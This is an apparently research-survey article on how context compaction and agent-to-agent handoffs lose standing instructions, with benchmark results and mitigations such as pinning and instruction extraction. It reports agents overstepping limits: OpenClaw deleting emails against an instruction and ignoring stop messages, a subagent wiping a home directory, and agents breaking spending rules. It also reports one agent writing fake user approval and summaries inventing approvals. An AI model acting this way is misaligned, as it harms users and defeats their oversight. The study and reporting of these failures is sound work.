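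A Bloom filter comes close to it. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item later, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the program never recorded the item. If all are 1, it probably did, though other items may have set the same bits. The filter therefore never misses a recorded item but sometimes accepts one that was never recorded.

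For a false positive rate of $\epsilon$, a well-designed filter needs about

$$1.44\,\log_2(1/\epsilon)$$

bits per item. At 1% false positives that is 9.6 bits, however long the items are, so 15,000 items take about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. No method without false negatives can do better than $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case, which is 6.6 bits per item or about 12.5 kilobytes.

Tirmazi and colleagues used this to test Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model that it would need the summary only for membership queries. After compaction they asked 200 questions, half of them about addresses from the list. They ran the test three times with different samples.

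The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. In a control with the full list still in the context, Opus 4.8 got the same questions wrong only 2% of the time, so compaction evidently caused the failure.

The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, a tenth of the size of the 18-kilobyte filter, but even a Bloom filter that small would be wrong on only about a third of the questions. The model filled the summaries with a plan for guessing and a description of the list, which mentioned its many phishing addresses and its Canadian hockey pages. This is a reasonable summary of the list, but it is almost useless for recognising a particular address.

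Tirmazi and colleagues present this as a snapshot of one service, model and prompt. The test is also unusually hard, because most agents don't need to remember 15,000 arbitrary strings, and a language model can't easily compute thousands of hashes while it writes. They suggest giving the agent a tool that maintains the filter outside the context. But a developer has to know the type of question in advance to choose such a tool. A filter with a 1% false positive rate works well for checking single packages, but if the user lists 100 packages that the project doesn't use, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

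### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers a single compaction, which is the most favourable case because later compactions can only remove more of the original information. Nobody has worked out how quickly errors accumulate over a series of compactions.

The theorem also covers only the summary's length in bits, not the computation required. A lower limit on that length applies to every method, but an upper limit only shows that some method exists, and a language model may be unable to carry it out. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary that reads the summary before choosing its question.

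The most important omission for working agents is that the interpreter can't look anything up, whereas many agents can reread files, repeat a search or ask the user. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's agent that compacts its context when the window is 80% full and saves the old context as a file it can search. It also stores any message or tool result above 10,000 tokens as a file and puts only the first 1,000 tokens in the context. The developer reports that this works well but gives no measurements.

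If an agent has such a file, its summary only has to help it find answers, not contain them all. But if the summary omits the $100 rule, the orchestrator has no particular reason to search its old history for such a rule. Inspect can prompt the model to save important information to files shortly before compaction, but the model still has to guess what it will need later, as it does when writing a summary.

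### Masking old tool output

The simplest alternative to a summary is to remove old tool output and leave everything else. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) call this observation masking in *The Complexity Trap*. Their program replaces each tool output older than the last ten turns with a placeholder and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in full. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar option for clearing old tool results.

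Masking saves a lot in coding, where tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Suppose each turn adds $a$ tokens of reasoning and action and $o$ tokens of output. After $t$ turns, with the last $M$ outputs kept, the history has about

$$ta + Mo$$

tokens instead of $t(a+o)$, ignoring the placeholders. For turns of 1,000 tokens with 84% output, that is about 40,000 tokens after 200 turns instead of 200,000. The first term keeps growing, so masking postpones the moment when the context is full but doesn't prevent it. Repeated summaries do.

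On a standard set of 500 programming tasks, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 54.8% with masking, 53.8% with summaries and 53.4% with the full history. These differences are too small to mean much. Masking cost $0.61 per task, summaries $0.64 and the full history $1.29. However, both methods lowered the solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, from 40.4% with the full history to 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

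Masking discards the content of old results. A coding agent can usually read a file again, but a repeated search or test may return a different result.

### Folding finished subtasks

A program can also compact the context when a subtask ends, rather than at a set token count. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two extra actions. "Branch" starts a subtask with its own instructions, and "return" ends it with a short message about the outcome. The program then removes the steps in between and keeps the message. *AgentFold* (2025) describes a more flexible version that can condense just the latest step or merge several earlier summaries into one.

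A branch is like a subagent, except that it starts with the main thread's context and the main thread waits for it. *Self-Manager* (2026) criticises both features, because the shared context lets irrelevant text interfere with the subtask and the waiting wastes time. The return message can also omit something important, as the delivery agent's report omitted the smudged label.

Folding worked best after training. Sun and colleagues tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 150 research questions, with a window of about 33,000 tokens for folding and summaries and ten times that for the full history:

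| Training | Folding | Summaries | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 38.6% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning designed for folding | 62.0% | – | – |

Without training, folding was less accurate than keeping the full history. When all three methods received the same training, folding answered only four more questions correctly than keeping the full history. The larger gain came from training that penalised the agent for doing bulky work in the main thread or straying outside a branch's task. This training requires access to the model's parameters, so developers who rent a closed model can't do it themselves.

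### Letting the model choose the moment

A fixed threshold may trigger compaction in the middle of a calculation. SelfCompact, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, lets the model decide when to compact and requires no training. At regular intervals, the program prompts the model to either compact or continue. A short rubric recommends compacting when a subtask is finished or the work is converging on an answer, and continuing when the model is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model has to quote evidence from its history for each condition.

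On three sets of web-search questions, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 46.4% with SelfCompact, 41.5% when it compacted at a fixed 30% of its window, and 36.6% with no compaction. When the model chose when to compact without the rubric, it scored 41.0%, so the gain over the fixed threshold came from adding the rubric. Li and colleagues report savings of 30 to 70% relative to no compaction, but the fixed threshold saved slightly more than SelfCompact for two of the three search models.

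An analysis of maths problems suggests that timing could matter even more. Across twelve fixed compactions per problem, a small Qwen model's answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping compaction whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real program could do this without already having the answers, but the result shows how much badly timed compaction can reduce accuracy.

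SelfCompact needs extra calls and a different rubric for each kind of task. Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and stronger models may need less guidance. Choosing a better moment to compact also doesn't reveal what later steps will need.

### Checking a summary against the next steps

Slipstream, the system in Chen and colleagues' paper, gathers a little evidence of what the agent will need before adopting a summary. When the history reaches the threshold, the agent keeps working with the full context while a second process writes the summary. The agent completes an average of 2.1 more steps in web browsing and 3.7 in coding before the summary is ready. These steps don't depend on the summary, so they provide an independent test of it.

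A judge, which is another call to a language model, looks in the summary for the facts and constraints that the agent used in those steps, and compares the agent's plan with the one the summary supports. If the judge's score is at least 7 out of 10, the program switches to the summary and adds the new steps. Otherwise it repairs the summary first.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom, who was the right answer. In Slipstream, the agent would have continued checking Tom next, using the full context, and the judge could have noticed that he was missing from the summary. About 90% of the failures Chen and colleagues found were omissions like this.

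Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 points across all settings, and tasks finished 11 to 40% sooner. The largest gain was for Qwen3.5-9B on coding tasks, from 22.0% to 30.8% at one compaction threshold. Running the summariser in the background without the judge saved time but left accuracy about the same. Anthropic now offers background compaction, though its overview doesn't describe such a check. The experiments used small models and compacted far more often than most deployed agents do, with coding thresholds of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

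Slipstream needs spare computing capacity and enough room in the context window for the agent to continue. It can detect only losses that matter soon. In coding, 88% of the errors first appeared within three steps. The $100 rule might not matter until the orchestrator is ready to buy something forty steps later, so a summary without it could easily pass.

### Keeping the text and querying it by program

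Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid compacting the input. They store the long text as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search or split it, then calls itself on the parts it needs. According to Salle and colleagues, this method beat a compaction agent built on GPT-5. The compaction agent scored 70.5 on a set of research questions but only 0.1 on a task where almost every line of the input affected the answer.

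As with Latent Briefing, the question is known before the text is condensed, so the communication limit doesn't apply. But each question takes more work, because the model may have to reread much of the text and has to write a search that finds the right passages. For the purchasing team, a search for "connectors" might miss the $100 rule, which mentions only a price and a request to ask first.

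## What compaction does to performance and to standing instructions

An agent can often recover what a summary leaves out, as when a coding agent rereads the files it has written. But if the purchasing team's orchestrator loses the $100 rule, it can't recover it this way, because the user gave the rule only in conversation. The experimental results are consistent with this, since task scores often hold up well under compaction while instructions about how to work tend to disappear. These experiments tested single agents, so for a team they show only what can happen to one member's context.

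### Scores on long tasks

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three benchmarks whose tasks can take an agent hours. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rewrites an existing program without access to the source code. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its history an average of 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times. At the highest, neither model averaged more than two compactions per run.

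Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench scores barely changed. The PostTrainBench results were too noisy to support a conclusion about any model.

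At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted more often than the others, but that doesn't fully explain its drop. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. Newer models may write better summaries, or may have had more practice during training at continuing from one. Salle and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. Their sample was small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, and the scores leave out runs that produced no valid result.

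None of the alternatives tested beat an ordinary summary, and some did much worse with particular models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 scored about the same on PaperBench, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.16 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half to 0.18. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult didn't help either, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24. Developers therefore can't assume that a compaction method tested with one model will suit another.

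Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is stored in files.

### When the facts are still available

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found that compaction made agents behave worse on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications. This happened even though an agent that forgets a fact can query the application again, which should make compaction less harmful.

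The researchers used MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser. At each of 590 compactions, they restored the applications to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the full recent history and sometimes with the new summary, for a total of 4,640 short runs. On the first action, agents with summaries made an average of 0.108 more errors per run than agents with the full history. From the second action on, they also repeated noticeably more of their earlier calls.

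Agents with summaries were also worse at recognising that they had finished. The researchers sampled the agent's next action several times at the last decision of each run. With a context limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had only the most recent part of the history. A summary may preserve the facts but make it less clear to the agent what it has just done. The experiment doesn't rule out simpler causes, such as a summary that misreports progress.

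In a second study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 90 AppWorld tasks three times each with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. As the context limit shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once. Compaction mostly left agents able to solve the same tasks, but less reliably.

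For each of 197 compactions, the researchers then ran the rest of the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it. The summary made the remaining work longer in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. In 11 cases, it lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Most compactions in failed runs had no effect on the chance of success, and some in successful runs reduced it. A developer therefore can't identify a bad summary just by checking whether the task failed.

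The AppWorld results are consistent with the flat scores on longer tasks. In the first study, AppWorld agents had limits of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, at most a tenth of the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues used, so each summary replaced nearly everything in the agent's context. Average scores also hide some of the loss in reliability, especially with only two runs per task.

A better summarising prompt can repair much of this damage. Min and colleagues rewrote the prompt using the most harmful compactions as examples. On new AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 68.5% in all three runs with the original prompt and 79.8% with the rewritten one, slightly above the 78.6% without compaction. On customer-service tasks, where the agent had to follow a company's policies, the score with the rewritten prompt was 62.5%, well below the 72.5% without compaction.

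### How quickly rules disappear

ProgramBench gives the agent three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, so in Salle and colleagues' runs a rule survived each compaction only if the new summary repeated it. The summarising prompt included a request for lasting constraints, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

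Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary still contained. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts and largely agreed with them. In most of the disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as present when the researcher thought it was missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

The simplest model of this loss is that each compaction removes each remaining rule with the same probability $d$, and that lost rules never return. The average number missing after $k$ compactions is then

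$$M_k = 3\big(1-(1-d)^k\big)$$

The loss at the first compaction gives $d = 0.92/3$, or about 31%. At that rate, two of the three rules would be missing after three compactions and nearly all three after ten. The measured loss is much slower. A rate of about 10% would match the loss after ten compactions, but it would give a loss of only 0.29 rules at the first, compared with the measured 0.92.

Averaging over different models could produce this pattern. Across all their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the runs lose 60% of their remaining rules at each compaction and the other half lose 2%. Each half has a constant rate, but their average doesn't:

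| Compaction | Rules missing, measured | Constant 31% loss | Invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| 15 | 2.41 | 2.99 | 1.89 |
| 30 | 2.65 | 3.00 | 2.18 |

The first compaction removes many rules from the half that tends to lose them. After a few more, that half has almost no rules left, so the average loss per compaction shrinks.

The mixture still falls short of the later measurements, perhaps because the runs that reach a thirtieth compaction aren't typical. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, compared with 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The late averages must therefore come mainly from the models that forget most, and the figure of 2.65 is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average. Part of the rise would then come from a change in which models are being averaged, but the combined figures can't show how much.

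### Which instructions summaries keep

Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between real users and coding agents. They extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the agent compacted its history, and the resulting summaries kept 81% of them.

The losses depended heavily on the type of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which includes what to build but not a request to pause.

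In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 instructions, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted each one into the first user message of long conversations, tool-use sessions and research sessions. On average, only 17% of the inserted instructions were still present after compaction.

Both figures can be right because they average different sets of results. The 17% is the plain average of 24 combinations of compaction method and session type, which kept between 0 and 98% of instructions. Six of those combinations used two methods that shorten text without using a language model to summarize it, and these kept almost no instructions. Without these six, the average is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini alone averaged 50%, but with one prompt it kept 98.0% of instructions in research sessions and 6.7% in ordinary conversations.

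The choice of summarising model alone could explain a gap this large. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, while Wang and colleagues mostly used small or medium-sized open-weight models.

Retention also depends on how much text follows the instruction. Wang and colleagues usually put about 100,000 tokens of other text after it. In tool-use sessions of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. The summaries were nearly the same length whether the session was short or long, so the summary of a long session had less room for each instruction. In the longer tool-use sessions, one open-weight model kept 36% of instructions from the first user message and 80% of those from the last.

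The artificial instructions don't explain much of the gap, even though an order to write numbers as words has little to do with most conversations. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 real constraints from GitHub issues, which are requests for changes to a software project, in the sessions where agents had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. The mix of instructions in SWE-chat explains only a little more of the gap, because summaries still kept 74% of the instructions that weren't feature requirements.

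The judging criteria differed too. Wang and colleagues counted an instruction as retained only if the summary stated it, while Salle and colleagues also counted instructions that were clearly implied. When a second model judged the SWE-chat summaries, measured retention fell from 81% to 75.5%, so the choice of judge matters but probably isn't the main cause of the gap between the two averages. Neither average is a good forecast for a particular agent. Its developer would need to test the actual model and prompt with the kinds of instructions its users give.

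Users can make an instruction somewhat more likely to survive compaction. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use sessions, marking an instruction as important raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% with the best open-weight setup. Repeating an instruction also helped, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to." According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

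The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and halted it. Accounts differ on how much it deleted. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. One command in Yue's screenshot was meant to delete everything before a certain date except emails on a keep list.

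Compaction is Yue's own explanation and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suggested the agent had other instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed something. Losing an instruction to compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop.

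Wang and colleagues built a similar situation to test whether compaction could cause such deletions. A gpt-oss-120b agent was told to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until instructed. They compacted its history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. They made 20 such summaries and continued from each five times, with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

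No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the rule and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Those 25 sessions came from only five summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain.

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so having the rule in context reduced violations but did not prevent them all. In one of those 13 sessions, the agent wrote a sentence that looked like the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

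### When a missing rule leads to a violation

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the same effect with seven models and nine workplace rules. In each episode, the agent received a rule (such as a ban on purchases above $100), worked on other things, and then was asked to do something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call, so the main result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

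With the full history in context, no agent broke a rule. After one compaction, agents broke a rule in 30% of episodes. The study's 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions, so each of these two rates comes from 189 episodes. The rate after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a further test with repeated compaction, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

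Chen also checked whether the rule was still in the context after compaction. With five of the models, it survived in 90 of 405 compacted episodes, and the agent never broke it in those 90. When the rule was missing, 38% of episodes ended in a violation. That is close to the 47% rate at which agents took the forbidden action when they had never received a rule.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by 6 points for widely accepted rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models usually refuse requests to break widely accepted rules anyway because of their training. Violations of the $100 limit rose by 43 points.

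To compare the summariser's effect with the agent's, Chen had three models write summaries for each other on the tasks with organisation-specific rules. The figures are the percentages of episodes with a violation:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. With a DeepSeek summary, it broke the rule in more than half of the episodes. The average rate of rule-breaking ranged from 9 to 60% across summarisers and from 29 to 55% across acting models. The summariser therefore had the larger effect, though each cell of the table contains only 15 episodes. GLM's summaries weren't reliable in every program. When Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a published software library, GLM broke the rule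 in 70% of 20 episodes.

Chen's episodes all end with a request that tests the rule, which makes violations much more likely than in ordinary work. Salle and colleagues found weaker effects. In the SWE-chat sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. When instructions did become relevant, the agents violated 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On ProgramBench, agents were about twice as likely to break a dropped rule as a kept one, but with only 26 violations, that difference could also be due to chance.

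Compaction also can't explain all rule-breaking. Of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule on two ProgramBench tasks, 10 did so before the first compaction. Compaction is most dangerous for an instruction that rarely applies but guards against something serious, such as the ban on deleting emails.

### Pinning

Pinning stores an instruction outside the history and reinserts it word for word after each compaction. With pinning, Chen's agents broke no rules in the main experiment. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens, which is negligible in a history of 10,000 tokens or more. The relevant rule still worked when Chen pinned it alongside 15 others.

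Pinning a rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as a purchase below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these actions, compared with 90% for agents with the full history. The pinned rule may have been easier to apply because it was prominent.

Some programs already protect part of the context from compaction. When Chen put the rule in a system message that compaction left untouched, violations did not increase, but they rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message. Keeping the oldest turn also prevented violations, because that turn contained the rule, but it wouldn't protect an instruction that the user adds later.

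Pinning works only for rules that someone has identified and can state in a sentence or two, so it can't cover expectations the user never put into words. The program must also update a pinned rule when the user changes it, or the agent will keep following the old version. The 13 deletions that remained in the inbox test are another reason for caution, although the rule appeared only once after compaction and many steps could follow. People who can place text in an agent's context can also deliberately interfere with compaction, a risk that pinning reduces but doesn't eliminate.

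### Extracting instructions automatically

Users seldom mark which of their sentences are standing instructions, and asking the summariser to preserve them all helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues did this, retention in ordinary conversations rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

A separate extractor produced much better results. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains an instruction that should still apply later. It receives the agent's previous reply, so it can interpret a phrase like "do that going forward", and the list of instructions found so far, so it doesn't record duplicates. The program keeps this list outside the history and adds it after each summary.

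The extractor caught 90 to 95% of the inserted instructions, depending on the type of session. It probably does better than a summariser because it reads one user message at a time and only has to find instructions, while a summariser has to compress 100,000 tokens and also keep track of the work. Extraction took at most about 13 seconds in total for a 100,000-token session on the researchers' own hardware.

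The researchers measured behaviour by asking a model to choose between a response that followed the instruction and one that broke it. It chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, close to chance, and 93 to 96% of the time with the extracted list. Part of this gain comes from the list's position near the end of the context. Without any compaction, the model chose correctly only 59 to 71% of the time, because the instruction was far back in a long context. Repeating an instruction near the end therefore seems to help even when the original is still in the context.

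The extractor was least successful with instructions about actions, such as whether to ask before running a command. It missed about 12% of these, and they often have the most serious consequences. Retention figures also don't count ordinary requests that the extractor wrongly records as lasting rules. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds new instructions and skips duplicates, so a developer would need another way to remove an instruction the user has withdrawn.

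For a few dangerous actions, the developer can enforce the rule in code instead of relying on the model's memory. In the inbox test, the deletion tool worked whether or not the user had approved. A tool that required a recorded approval would have blocked all of those deletions, whatever the summary contained. In the purchasing team, the program could refuse any order above $100 until the user confirms it. An instruction like "pause for review if the plan starts to look wrong" is much harder to turn into code, so the orchestrator would still need it in its context.

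## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

Pinning keeps an instruction in one agent's context, but a different agent may do the work. In a handoff, one agent transfers all or part of a task to another in a written message. An orchestrator hands off work when it briefs a subagent, and the subagent returns its results in a report.

A handoff, like compaction, replaces a long history with a short text. After compaction, though, the same agent continues in the same role and can often reopen a saved copy of what it lost. The agent receiving a handoff has its own role, may have different tools, and usually can't look anything up in the sender's record. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tell their subagents in the prompt, "that report is all they will receive from you."

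### The $100 rule on its way to the buyer

Suppose the purchasing team gains a buyer, an agent that places orders. The user told the orchestrator to "buy nothing above $100 without asking me", and the orchestrator now writes to the buyer about the $140 order. The rule can get damaged in several ways:

| Message to the buyer | What happened to the rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 20 eight-pin connectors, $140." | It vanished. | The buyer orders. |
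| "Order 20 eight-pin connectors, $140. The user likes to keep an eye on purchases above $100." | It became advice. | The buyer orders and perhaps mentions the price. |
| "Order 20 eight-pin connectors, $140. Purchases above $100 need approval." | It lost the name of the person who must approve. | The buyer finds the reviewer's approval of the plan and orders. |

The last message is the hardest to catch, because every statement in it is true.

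*MasDrift* measures how often this kind of damage leads to a forbidden action. In one of its 600 tasks, agents must check vendor payments and prepare them for release, but may issue nothing until the user approves. The tool that issues payments is available throughout, and nobody tries to trick the agents. Single agents took a forbidden action in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and teams with three levels in 19.8%. The deeper teams also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. Networks of equal agents took forbidden actions in only 0.7% of tasks, but finished 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised teams.

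*MasDrift* also recounts a real case from July 2026. A user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to the agent's full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

### When a requirement becomes a caveat

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how rewording weakens a rule that an agent has already understood. Each task contains a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action. In one task, an agent has to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing.

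One model call reads the full record and identifies the blocker. A second call writes the handoff, and a third, the executor, uses it to choose an action without access to the full policy. The first call identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 episodes of the main test, so the later failures can't come from a missed rule.

A complete blocker has four parts: the blocked action, the condition that would lift the block, the person who can lift it, and what to do in the meantime. For the $100 rule, these are "don't order", "until this purchase is approved", "by the user", and "ask the user now".

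The researchers tested five kinds of rewording. For each, a matched control passed on the blocker unchanged, with the same tasks and models. The table gives one version of each kind, with 72 or 120 episodes per row:

| How the blocker reached the executor | Stop survived | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (controls) | 100% | 0% |
| Compression: a chain of ever shorter summaries | 2.8% | 31.9% |
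| Convergence: repeated assurances that the risk is low | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: the blocker appears as a change to an existing plan | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Ownership deferral: the approval is left to a later agent | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Precedent: a similar case got approval before | 61.7% | 24.2% |

A stop counts as surviving only if the handoff still makes the action depend on resolving the blocker. In the vendor example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it "a formality". The executor acknowledged the gap and asked to send the summary anyway.

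Compression removed the most stops, but ownership deferral led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because a message that leaves approval to "whoever comes next" can look like permission to proceed. Compression did much less harm when the summary had to keep a fixed set of fields. The stop then remained 72.2% of the time, and no forbidden action followed.

The conditions were designed to encourage these rewordings, so the rates show how harmful each one is, not how often it happens in ordinary work. The executor was also told to trust the handoff and not to stop because of a caveat, so a softened rule had little chance of working. The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning took one in 58.3% of episodes.

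### Limits that ordinary summaries drop or invent

Models also weaken rules when nobody encourages them to. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations that contained useful facts and limits on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". A judge scored each limit 1 if it was unchanged, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was absent. Limits averaged about 0.80 in free-form summaries. When summaries were capped at 25 words, that average fell to about 0.57, while the score for facts stayed close to the maximum.

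The original wording of a limit also mattered. When a private fact came with a vague phrase like "use discretion", the receiving agent revealed it in 38 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. With an explicit restriction, the rate fell below 15%. A user who wants a limit to hold across several agents is therefore better off stating it as a rule from the start.

Facts also disappear when an agent treats them as secondary in its summary. In Li and Wang's simulated bank, subagents looked up customers and an orchestrator decided whether to escalate a case. Qwen2.5-32B's reports lost 22 of 26 facts that were relevant to the bank's rules and had to pass through two handoffs, while GPT-4.1-mini's lost one of 18. The orchestrator failed to escalate when the missing fact was a sign of risk, and escalated an innocent case when the missing fact cleared the customer, such as a different date of birth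 from the person on a watch list. The agents handled the whole case correctly in only 8 of 596 episodes, so these models were poor at the job even apart from the handoffs.

Summaries can also add rules. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked compaction summaries for permissions and restrictions that the record didn't support. An agent receiving a summary from a teammate would be even less able to check it. Two open-weight models invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%. Invented approvals are rare but dangerous. When Chu replaced them with neutral text and reran the next agent, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

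Some of the invented restrictions came from a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." After Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### Summaries of summaries

In all these cases, the sender had the information and could have passed it on. A team can also lose something that none of its agents has worked out yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules to study this. In one, the screen has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, and one button starts a timer that ends the game after three moves. The player has to discover all of this. An agent almost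 never wins on its first attempt without help, but nearly always does when given the rules in a 300-character note.

Each attempt earns 0 to 5 points. Liu compared four ways of playing eight attempts in a row, with a new starting position each time:

| Arrangement | What carries over to the next attempt | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | one agent plays throughout and keeps everything | $M$ |
| Record relay | a new agent receives the full record of earlier attempts | $F$ |
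| Compaction relay | a new agent receives 300 characters, written from the full record | $C$ |
| Relay | a new agent receives 300 characters, written from the previous note and one attempt | $R$ |

Each arrangement differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

$$M - R = \underbrace{(M-F)}_{\text{new agent}} + \underbrace{(F-C)}_{\text{one summary}} + \underbrace{(C-R)}_{\text{summaries of summaries}}$$

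On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most points, changing the agent did not lower its average score over the last four attempts, which was 4.24 with the same agent and 4.29 with a new one. Writing one summary lowered the average by 0.82 to 3.47, and writing each summary from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82 to 1.65. That last step accounted for 70% of the total loss of 2.59 points, compared with 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

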